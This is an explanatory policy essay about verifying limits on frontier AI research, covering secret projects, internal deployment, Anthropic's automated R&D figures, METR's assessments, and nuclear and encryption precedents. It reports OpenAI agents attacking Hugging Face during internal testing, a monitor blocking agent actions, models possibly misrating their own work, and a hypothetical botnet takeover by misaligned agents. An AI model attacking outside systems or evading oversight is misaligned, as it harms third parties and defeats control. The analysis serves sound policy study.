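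The team would be more likely to get caught when it tried to scale up. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so it might want time on a big monitored cluster, where inspectors checking training runs would see an unfamiliar technique in the code and so detect the research. But if the team found another improvement as large as the transformer, it might not need the cluster. A 90-day run on its own chips would then achieve as much as about 7 × 10²⁴ operations do with today's methods, more than twice what DeepSeek-V3 took to train.

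*Publications.* Review before publication would stop a team that wanted to obey the law but had misunderstood it. Academics who opposed the ban might simply post their results online, where anyone could find them. A state team would publish nothing. A lack of publications has sometimes been a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Allies might be building a bomb. Under a worldwide ban, though, a lack of publications would be normal, so it would not suggest a secret program.

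If each of a project's ten members had an independent 5 per cent chance of informing on it in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 40 per cent in the first year and 64 per cent over two years. With only three members, the first-year chance would be 14 per cent. Members who were friends and believed in the project would be less likely to inform than these figures assume. Iraq's nuclear programme employed thousands of people and still lasted nine years.

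The team's chances of avoiding detection depend heavily on who it works for. Inside a declared company, it would have to get past auditors, code review and its own colleagues. If it worked for a state that wanted the project to succeed, the main threats would be informants and foreign spies. Barnett adds that a state might refuse to open its classified research programmes even if none of them broke the rules, leaving its rivals no way to be sure it was complying.

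### Nuclear secrecy and cryptography

The United States has tried to restrict research before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. This "born secret" rule has lasted, partly because the state employed most of the experts and could recognise the sensitive facts, such as how much plutonium a bomb needs. It also helped that anyone who learned the design still needed plutonium to build a bomb.

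The rule did not keep the secrets from everyone. The Soviet Union had a bomb three years after the Act. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information came out elsewhere. As a result, the Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

Controls on encryption were much less effective. From the 1950s the US government treated it as a munition and required a licence to export it. But academics published powerful new methods in the 1970s, and in 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that soon spread over the internet. Activists printed code in books and on T-shirts to mock the rules. Banks and software companies wanted strong encryption, and ordinary computers could run it. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech under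 the First Amendment, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls.

AI research has something in common with both encryption and nuclear weapons. A new algorithm can spread like an encryption program, and many companies want it. But using it to train a leading model still takes thousands of chips, which governments can control as they did plutonium. Cryptographers also only had to deal with export licensing rules, whereas the draft agreement would make the research itself a crime.

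Governments have sometimes paid weapons scientists to do peaceful work. In 1994, for example, several governments set up a centre to do this for former Soviet scientists. An AI agreement could put many more researchers out of a job, and paying them would give them one less reason to join a secret project.

### Objections to a ban

A ban on publishing and teaching would affect ordinary university work. Scher and colleagues reply that they want a narrow ban with exceptions for applications, and that most researchers would obey the law. Neither point would help much in American courts, which have already treated code as speech. A government could more easily stop funding the research than forbid people to discuss it.

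The boundary is also vague. The draft covers research that would "materially advance" progress toward superintelligence, but researchers often can't predict what their work will lead to. Its technical body would answer questions and reclassify research as needed. A director who saw a security risk could move the boundary immediately for thirty days, so a legal project might become illegal halfway through. Registering their plans would at least let researchers find out whether a project was allowed before they began.

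AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a rule that avoids this problem. During a temporary pause, governments could require companies to spend all their compute on inference (running existing models). Inspectors would check what the chips were doing and wouldn't have to judge anyone's ideas. The rule would stop harmless experiments along with dangerous ones, but it would be easier to enforce.

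Interviewing researchers, monitoring their computers and tracking their jobs would give governments powers they could misuse. Scher names political repression among the dangers, and suggests automated review that involves a human only when it finds a possible violation. Scher and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny than this monitoring does, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has little reason to accept the risks of monitoring to prevent such a race.

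A ban might also stop research that makes AI safer. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but safety research overlaps with the research it would ban. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make them more useful. In Mint, researchers propose internationally governed "scientific preserves", where training-capable chips would remain available. These would protect some safety research, but people working there could also legally learn things the ban is meant to keep anyone from learning.

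### When AI systems do the research

Automated research on monitored chips should be easier to observe than human research. An AI system needs chips for every step, and whoever runs it can record what it writes, whereas a person can work on an idea while out for a walk without an inspector knowing. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

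Somebody still has to read the records. OpenAI failed to do so in time when its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft want to place auditors inside the leading companies and make companies report how much of their research is automated and how they divide their research spending. In August 2026, Anthropic put the automated share of its research at 26 per cent, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year. Auditors could check how it arrived at that number.

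Suppose that AI systems replace eight of the ten researchers in the example and run on some of the same 320 hidden chips. With two people left, the chance of an informant in the first year falls from 40 per cent to about 10 per cent. There are also fewer people to interview or to notice missing from their old jobs, so the chips are almost the only thing left to find. Scher argues more generally that a violator now needs both experts and compute, but may later need only compute.

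Whether automation helps inspectors depends largely on where the capable models are when a ban begins. The authority can watch most of what the models do if they exist only in monitored data centres, but if anyone can download them, anyone with a hidden cluster can use them in place of a research staff. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, so governments have little time to decide whether to restrict capable models to monitored data centres.

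## Where AI development and use overlap

Unlike a stored bomb, an AI model can help its makers design the next one. It may start doing so within days of finishing training. People inside the company are then using a system that, as far as anyone outside knows, is still in development.

### One model from training to copies

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it widely, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. The company had the model by February 2026 and held back its wider release until June, according to a later post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog article critical of the company. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its researchers about a version called Mythos Preview, and the median respondent estimated that it raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. Anthropic announced the model in April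 and let selected organisations use it.

The table follows a closed model like Mythos through these stages and on to copying.

| Stage | Who can observe it | Harm already possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer; outsiders may see the building and its power supply | Theft of methods or of partly trained weights |
| Testing | The developer and any evaluators it invites | Agents reaching systems outside the test |
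| Internal deployment | Staff; outsiders learn what the company discloses | Misuse by staff, sabotage of code, faster work on the next model |
| Limited access | Chosen customers as well; rivals learn that the model exists | Misuse by a customer, or by someone with a stolen login |
| Public release | Anyone with an account | Misuse on a large scale, distillation |
| Copying | The original developer, if it notices odd traffic; everyone, once a copy is published | Use without safeguards or logs |

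Visibility can fall from one row to the next. Outsiders can partly see a large training run, but when it ends, the company can use the same chips to run the model for its staff, and satellite photographs will look the same. Outsiders then have less evidence than they did during training, even though the model has become much more useful.

The measured lag between closed and open models leaves out the time a company keeps a model to itself before release. If a company does this for four months and an open model catches up four months after release, the measured lag is four months, but the company had the capability eight months before everyone else.

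### Use that outsiders cannot see

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from development because an internally deployed system is already doing useful work for the company that built it. The system may also be more dangerous than the version customers get. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and they may let these models change code or launch training runs.

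Customers want a product that stays the same from week to week, but a company can retrain an internal model every day and split it into variants for different teams. There may therefore be no particular day when testing ends and deployment begins.

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, regardless of what the company discloses. Internal use gives outsiders none of these sources. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of the subject, acknowledged a significant information gap about how companies were deploying AI internally.

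Anthropic can see much of what its own AI agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic published it, and they can't check the count.

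Inviting evaluators in helps, but their judgement can arrive late. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had trained at least two more models, going by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

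### Systems that work on their successors

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to find a better way to train the next model. The agent writes code, runs experiments overnight and recommends a change, which the engineer adopts. The engineer is using an existing model to develop a new one. A rule meant to cover only development would therefore have to govern how the company uses its existing models, and a rule on use would also regulate research.

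The closest nuclear equivalent may be a reactor that makes plutonium while it generates electricity. But the plutonium doesn't make the reactor better at producing plutonium, whereas a better AI model may be better at improving the next model.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of this is going on. Its scale, described in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area measured.

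Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. A company would struggle to rate this much work by hand, but a model that misjudged its own contribution would bias the result.

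The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the index measured shares of working time. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the work on which people and AI collaborate.

Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff so that METR could directly estimate the company's speed of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the benchmark figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster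 growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

A doubling in the speed of AI development could be the start of a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, or it could be a single gain. Suppose a new generation of models used to take 12 months and now takes six. If every generation halves the time again, the next ones take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole series fits into one year. But the remaining improvements may get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, in which case each generation will keep taking six months.

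There are several reasons to doubt that a self-sustaining loop had begun by October 2026. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, and only slightly through autonomous work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In informal polls, staff estimated their own productivity gain at about twelvefold, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if each researcher works faster, a company can still be held up waiting for experiments to finish.

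The benchmark result is also less certain than it looks. The tasks are easy to verify, so the scores may overstate progress on messier work, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analysis methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

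METR, however, saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably had not met this threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the company's direction.

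Anthropic now waits 14 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and *Same Song, New Ticker* expresses doubt that outsiders could tell whether the company kept to such limits. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the company's plan to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', which could help with this.

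### Could a large advance stay secret?

A company might want to hide how fast its research is going. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do most of its research and soon surpass people in every important field. If others found out, rivals might speed up their own work, foreign spies might try to steal the model, and the company's own government might shut it down or take it over. A government running such a project would also have reason to keep it secret, because surprise could give it a large military advantage. The essay calls a secret advance of this kind "somewhat unlikely, but plausible".

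Its main argument is that the team could be small, because a few researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, which the company can monitor constantly and whose memories it can erase. If each person had the same 5 per cent yearly chance of informing as the researchers with 320 chips, a team of 300 would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of keeping the secret for six months, while a team of ten would have about a 3 in 4 chance. Six months might be enough if the advance is fast.

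A leaker would also have to be believed. People have heard many exaggerated claims about AI, so they might not be very alarmed if another employee announced that research had sped up enormously. A commenter on the essay replied that a whistleblower could bring model outputs, logs or internal correspondence, which made the author somewhat more optimistic that people would believe such a warning.

Espionage is more likely to reveal an advance to rival states than to the public. Western governments knew about the Soviet biological programme for more than two years before Moscow publicly admitted to it, and a foreign intelligence service that penetrated an AI company would have good reason to keep its findings secret. The size of the data centres is less of an obstacle to secrecy than it seems, because most of them would exist before the advance began, and a data centre serving customers looks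 much like one running AI researchers. An analyst might notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers needed, but only by knowing how much computing power each customer request used.

Companies also need money from investors, who like to see products and users. The essay's mid-range guess at the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion. A company could keep selling weaker models while using its best ones internally, or find private backers willing to wait. But another reader expected competition from cheap models to limit the value of a secret lead, which would make the lead harder to finance.

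Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 suggests that commercial need forces some disclosure. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month, and disclosed in an amendment that it had met its research threshold. But it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this partly by arguing that explaining the acceleration would help others go faster. The public therefore learned that research had sped up, but not much about how. A state project sells no shares, so it would not face even this pressure to disclose.

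### Where the law draws the line

The EU's AI Act starts from the usual distinction between development and use. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service". Article 2(6) also excludes models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that a company using AI to develop its next commercial model should not qualify for this second exclusion, because its research is aimed at a product.

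Internal use can still count as putting a system into service, because Article 3(11) includes supply for a company's "own use". But the definition refers to use in the Union, so it may not cover a laboratory that runs its model only in California.

The duties that matter most here are those for general-purpose models, which apply once a provider places a model on the market. For the most capable models, they include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Under Recital 97, which guides interpretation of the Act, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal deployment. But the same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing others with a product or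 service and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research agents fit this description, and a regulator could answer that the agents are essential to the company's next product, but nobody has tested either argument.

One duty under the EU AI Act can begin before a model goes on the market. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The more detailed reports under the Act's code of practice are due only when the model goes on the market.

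California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, deal with internal use more directly. Both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, and developers have to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model. But large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary of these internal risks, normally every three months.

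Neither law defines "extensive" use. Kwon and Casper add that regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results and cannot check the summaries independently. Three months is also a long time at the present pace, since Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

The New York and California laws differ in some details. New York requires large developers to register, so the state will at least know whom to ask, and gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. California allows 15 days but protects employees who report dangers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would add confidential federal reports on internal use. Fist, Khan and colleagues also describe an AI Incident Reporting Act in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which would cover internal models able to automate AI research. Neither bill had become law when the paper was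 written.

### A difference of degree

Even if development and use overlap, one could still defend the distinction between them, because public release is far easier to observe than training or internal use. Within hours of a release, thousands of people with no obligation to the company are trying the model. Regulators can start at release without first having to discover that the model exists. On this view, development and use are two ends of a scale, and the law can treat a model more strictly as it moves from development toward use.

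The defence works well for harms that depend on many people having access, such as fraud or routine hacking by customers, because these become likely at about the time the model becomes visible to outsiders. It works less well for theft of the weights or for a model speeding up work on its successors, because both can happen while outsiders see almost nothing.

Released models can also give a misleading picture of what is happening inside AI companies. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are counted. Outsiders can test released models, but the results may be inconclusive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models' abilities in AI research are getting harder to measure.

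## Which stage to regulate

A government that wants to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon has several options, and each calls for different evidence. It could punish anyone who tries, or make developers test their models for such abilities before release. It could also limit the large training runs that produce capable models, or restrict the research that makes those runs cheaper.

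| Rule on | What someone has to detect | By when | Who could detect it | If they miss it | Cost to permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses | A harmful act and who was behind it | Soon enough to punish the culprit or prevent a repeat | Victims, police, AI companies with logs | The harm has happened, and the culprit may strike again | Low, since most users and developers carry on as before |
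| Release | A dangerous ability, or a release without tests | Before release, above all for open weights | Evaluators for the ability, anyone for the release | Customers get a dangerous model, and nobody can recall open copies | Testing costs and weeks or months of delay |
| Large training runs | A secret run, or a declared one above the limit | Before the run ends, which may take months or only days | Inspectors, chip makers, intelligence agencies | The model exists, and someone can copy it | Inspections at data centres, and useful models that come late or never |
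| Research | A forbidden project | Before the results spread | Colleagues, auditors, intelligence agencies | Nobody can withdraw the method, and limits on training weaken | Censorship, surveillance of researchers, lost safety work |

Rules lower in the table take effect earlier, but they need evidence that is harder to get and they interfere with more legitimate work. Regulating training is appealing largely because it involves watching the fewest actors. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, while huge numbers of people use AI models and the researchers who can advance the frontier may number in the tens of thousands.

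### Rules on use

Advocates of use rules point out that AI is general-purpose. A model that can help a terrorist grow a virus can also help a company make a vaccine, so lawmakers would struggle to define which models are dangerous enough to ban. But they can define an attempt to make a biological weapon, which many countries already treat as a crime. Such a law also doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper, because it applies however much compute went into the model. Vaynman and Volpe reached a similar conclusion about military AI because inspecting code is so intrusive, and Klyman and Piliero did so because finished models are so hard to contain.

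Liability can also hold companies responsible for harmful uses by making them pay for the damage they cause. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that liability already makes misbehaving agents expensive, and that the two leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission. Aditya Sinha, who discusses this argument in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, accepts that liability is the right instrument but points out that it works only after the harm. Customers would not have punished OpenAI for its agents' attack on Hugging Face by going elsewhere either, because the target was a third party.

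Liability also gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than $100 million a year on prevention, although spending $1 billion might be worthwhile for everyone else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as wanting both liability and regulation, and agrees with him.

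The case for regulating use is strongest for frequent harms that society can absorb, such as fraud, because each incident helps the police and courts deal with the next. It is much weaker for an epidemic, which an AI provider can try to prevent by refusing dangerous requests, but only while it controls the model.

### Rules on release

The release of a leading model is hard for a regulator to miss, and testers can check the model for dangerous abilities before customers get it. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump's June 2026 order asked for a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days.

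A longer wait before release gives testers more time, but it can shorten the head start that defenders have over attackers. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months. If developers of closed models had to wait 90 days and developers of open models in other countries did not, the head start might shrink to one month. With a 30-day wait, it would be about three months. The loss would be smaller if the open developers learned by copying the closed models, since they would have to wait for those models to be released. Companies could also let defenders use a model during the wait, much as Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos.

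The larger companies already test their models before release, so thezvi doubts that requiring this by law would have much effect without a way to act on the results. He also can't see how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

A rule that starts at release also misses harm from internal use. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, so even a perfect check before release would have come too late. Amodei has proposed checkpoints that could begin earlier. For example, a model able to escape ordinary containment would need certification before its developer could take the next step, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*.

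Somebody has to decide whether a model has reached a checkpoint. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading company embed outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and it committed Anthropic to doing so. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sinha objects that bank examiners work for the regulator, while these evaluators are there at the invitation of the company they evaluate. According to thezvi, the companies have since given evaluators useful access, but less than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

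Sinha warns that certification could also freeze the current ranking of companies, which would protect those already ahead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes a related objection in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He doesn't want a handful of companies from one country to write the rules under an exemption from competition law.

### Limits on development

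The case for acting earlier is that some harms leave no opportunity for a response. Scher and colleagues consider human extinction possible if developers build superintelligence too soon. If a system could defeat attempts to shut it down, knowing which company had built it would make little difference.

Amodei's worry is less extreme. He thinks that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack, but if one began during training or testing, rules that apply only at release would not have prevented it.

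Development limits are useful only if people use the extra time. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on making models safer, before AI reaches critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

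A limit could delay medical advances. Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year delay in those cures would lead to many deaths, a far greater harm than any from inspecting data centres. Supporters of a limit therefore have to believe that the danger is serious and that the delay would reduce it. Narrow medical systems could still make progress, but they probably couldn't do everything a more capable general model could.

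In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) favours slowing AI development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In response, thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If so, his main objection is practical, and better verification might overcome it. But verification wouldn't change his mind if he would still refuse because of the benefits of AI.

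### Choosing something to measure

A middle position is to regulate something that inspectors can measure and that roughly tracks the danger. Compute thresholds are the best-known example. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder one, a US-China limit on the gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. It argues that AI systems need huge amounts of new computing capacity to improve themselves, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay.

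A rough calculation supports this. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have made each operation about three times as useful each year, for combined growth of about 15-fold a year. If the two countries built no new capacity but replaced all their chips every year with ones that did 1.6 times as much per watt, combined growth would fall to 4.8-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain would take 4.4 years instead of 2.6.

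The delay could be longer, because researchers need compute to find better methods. But a company could get around the limit for a while by moving chips from serving customers to training. Inspectors could verify the number of gigawatts fairly easily, but they would learn nothing about how dangerous the resulting models were.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested in August 2026 that governments set thresholds for automated research in advance. Governments could then agree on a response before any company had reached a threshold and had something to lose. Deciding early would also help because legislatures are slow, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

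Automation is closer to the feared danger than electricity is, but it is harder to measure. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent, for example, came from its own models' ratings. A law would also have to specify whether a threshold applies to a single model or to the whole company, since Anthropic gave different answers for the two in November.

A rule that makes companies wait before using a new model to help improve future ones does not require measuring the speed of research. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90. If a generation of models takes six months, a 14-day wait adds at most 8 per cent and a 90-day wait at most 50 per cent. If AI cut the work to one month, the 90-day wait would make each generation take up to four times as long. The rule would therefore slow companies most when research was fastest. The delays could be shorter than these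 figures, because a company can continue its research with older models while it waits.

To enforce the wait, an inspector has to know when it began. A company that retrains an internal model every day could describe a large improvement as another routine update. Evaluators inside the company might notice, but a foreign government would struggle to find out. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. This kind of delay is easier to define, but outsiders would still need to see what the chips were doing to confirm it.

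### Agreements in order of difficulty

In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries by how hard they would be to reach. The Times of Israel describes four levels, from easiest to hardest:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as helping people make biological weapons
2. tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body
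3. a "speed limit" on AI systems that can improve themselves
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause

This order depends more on how much each government would have to give up than on how easily others could check. Inspectors would probably have more trouble detecting a state secretly using an AI model to design a biological weapon than finding a large data centre. But most governments have little to gain from helping terrorists design one, so they are less likely to cheat. A speed limit is harder because each side fears what the other could gain by breaking it.

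Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Sinha replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas nobody has built a way to measure the speed of self-improving AI. A speed limit on AI would need to restrict something measurable instead, such as new computing capacity or the date when a company may start using a model. SALT I similarly limited launchers as a substitute for missiles.

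According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be difficult to verify. The difficulty depends on what the pause covers. Inspectors can check that a data centre has no power much more easily than they can distinguish permitted from forbidden research, so a complete shutdown would be easier to verify than a limit on the speed of development. It would also be far more disruptive, since customers would lose their AI services. If the data centres stayed open for customers, inspectors would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use.

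Amodei also wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop it from copying American models. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies need as large a lead as possible so that they can slow down. The Indian Express reports that he thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years could make later limits easier to negotiate.

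China might distrust the offer because of those years. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Trump also rejected the plan, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If both governments believe this, each will prefer racing to an agreement that would make it lose the lead.

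### The White House accord and the US-China dialogue

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these measures limits what a company may train. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that violated the accord would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's disapproval.

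Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". In his November essay, Amodei praises the accord for encouraging steps similar to embedded evaluators, but he also wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI and a slower pace at the frontier.

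The United States and China have mainly agreed to keep talking. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November. They have not promised to limit training, test models or admit inspectors. Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that they also find ways to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

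The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could explain before Beijing decided it was an attack, provided the company had noticed and told its own government.

Sharing information about incidents might also make later limits more attractive. Sinha describes a model of an AI race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the country behind it races to catch up. In the model, the follower stops racing if it starts to believe that a catastrophe would be more damaging, but not if it gets fewer chips. Detailed evidence of what agents have done could change a government's beliefs in this way. It could also show the government what the other side's agents can do, which may give both sides a reason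 to share as little as possible.

### Owning the dangerous part

In a 1946 report, a group of American officials and scientists concluded that inspection would not be enough to control atomic energy and proposed that an international authority own the dangerous activities itself. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory.

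The Acheson-Lilienthal report gave several reasons for doubting inspection. If each country ran its own plants, rivalry would tempt governments to divert material, and inspectors would have to find small violations inside large lawful operations. Able scientists would not want to spend their careers as police. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they inspected.

Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under licence, including medical research and some kinds of power generation. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

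Ownership would also make violations easier to recognise. If only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, an enrichment plant run by a government would be a violation whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still have to find the plant, but they would not have to determine whether the uranium was for a reactor or a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishments for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto them. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. In December a UN commission voted ten to none to approve a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet support.

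Historians disagree about whether a more generous offer could have succeeded. Baruch's rule on vetoes gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse, but in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the vote. Spies had already given him much of what the United States was offering to share. The authority's staff would also have surveyed Soviet mines and industry while only the United States had atomic bombs, and their surveys might have revealed which sites to attack.

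Some people now propose that governments build advanced AI together, through a project with the only legal licence to train the most capable models. This would restore the advantage of ownership, because any other training run of that size would be illegal and inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. They would still have to distinguish training from running models for customers.

The project would face the same dispute over who gives up an advantage first. Amodei's plan to widen the American lead before negotiating limits resembles the American decision to keep the bomb until controls were in place, and the *Global Times* complaint about monopoly resembles the Soviet one. If China had to reveal its data centres first, it could lose security, and the United States could still change its mind afterwards.

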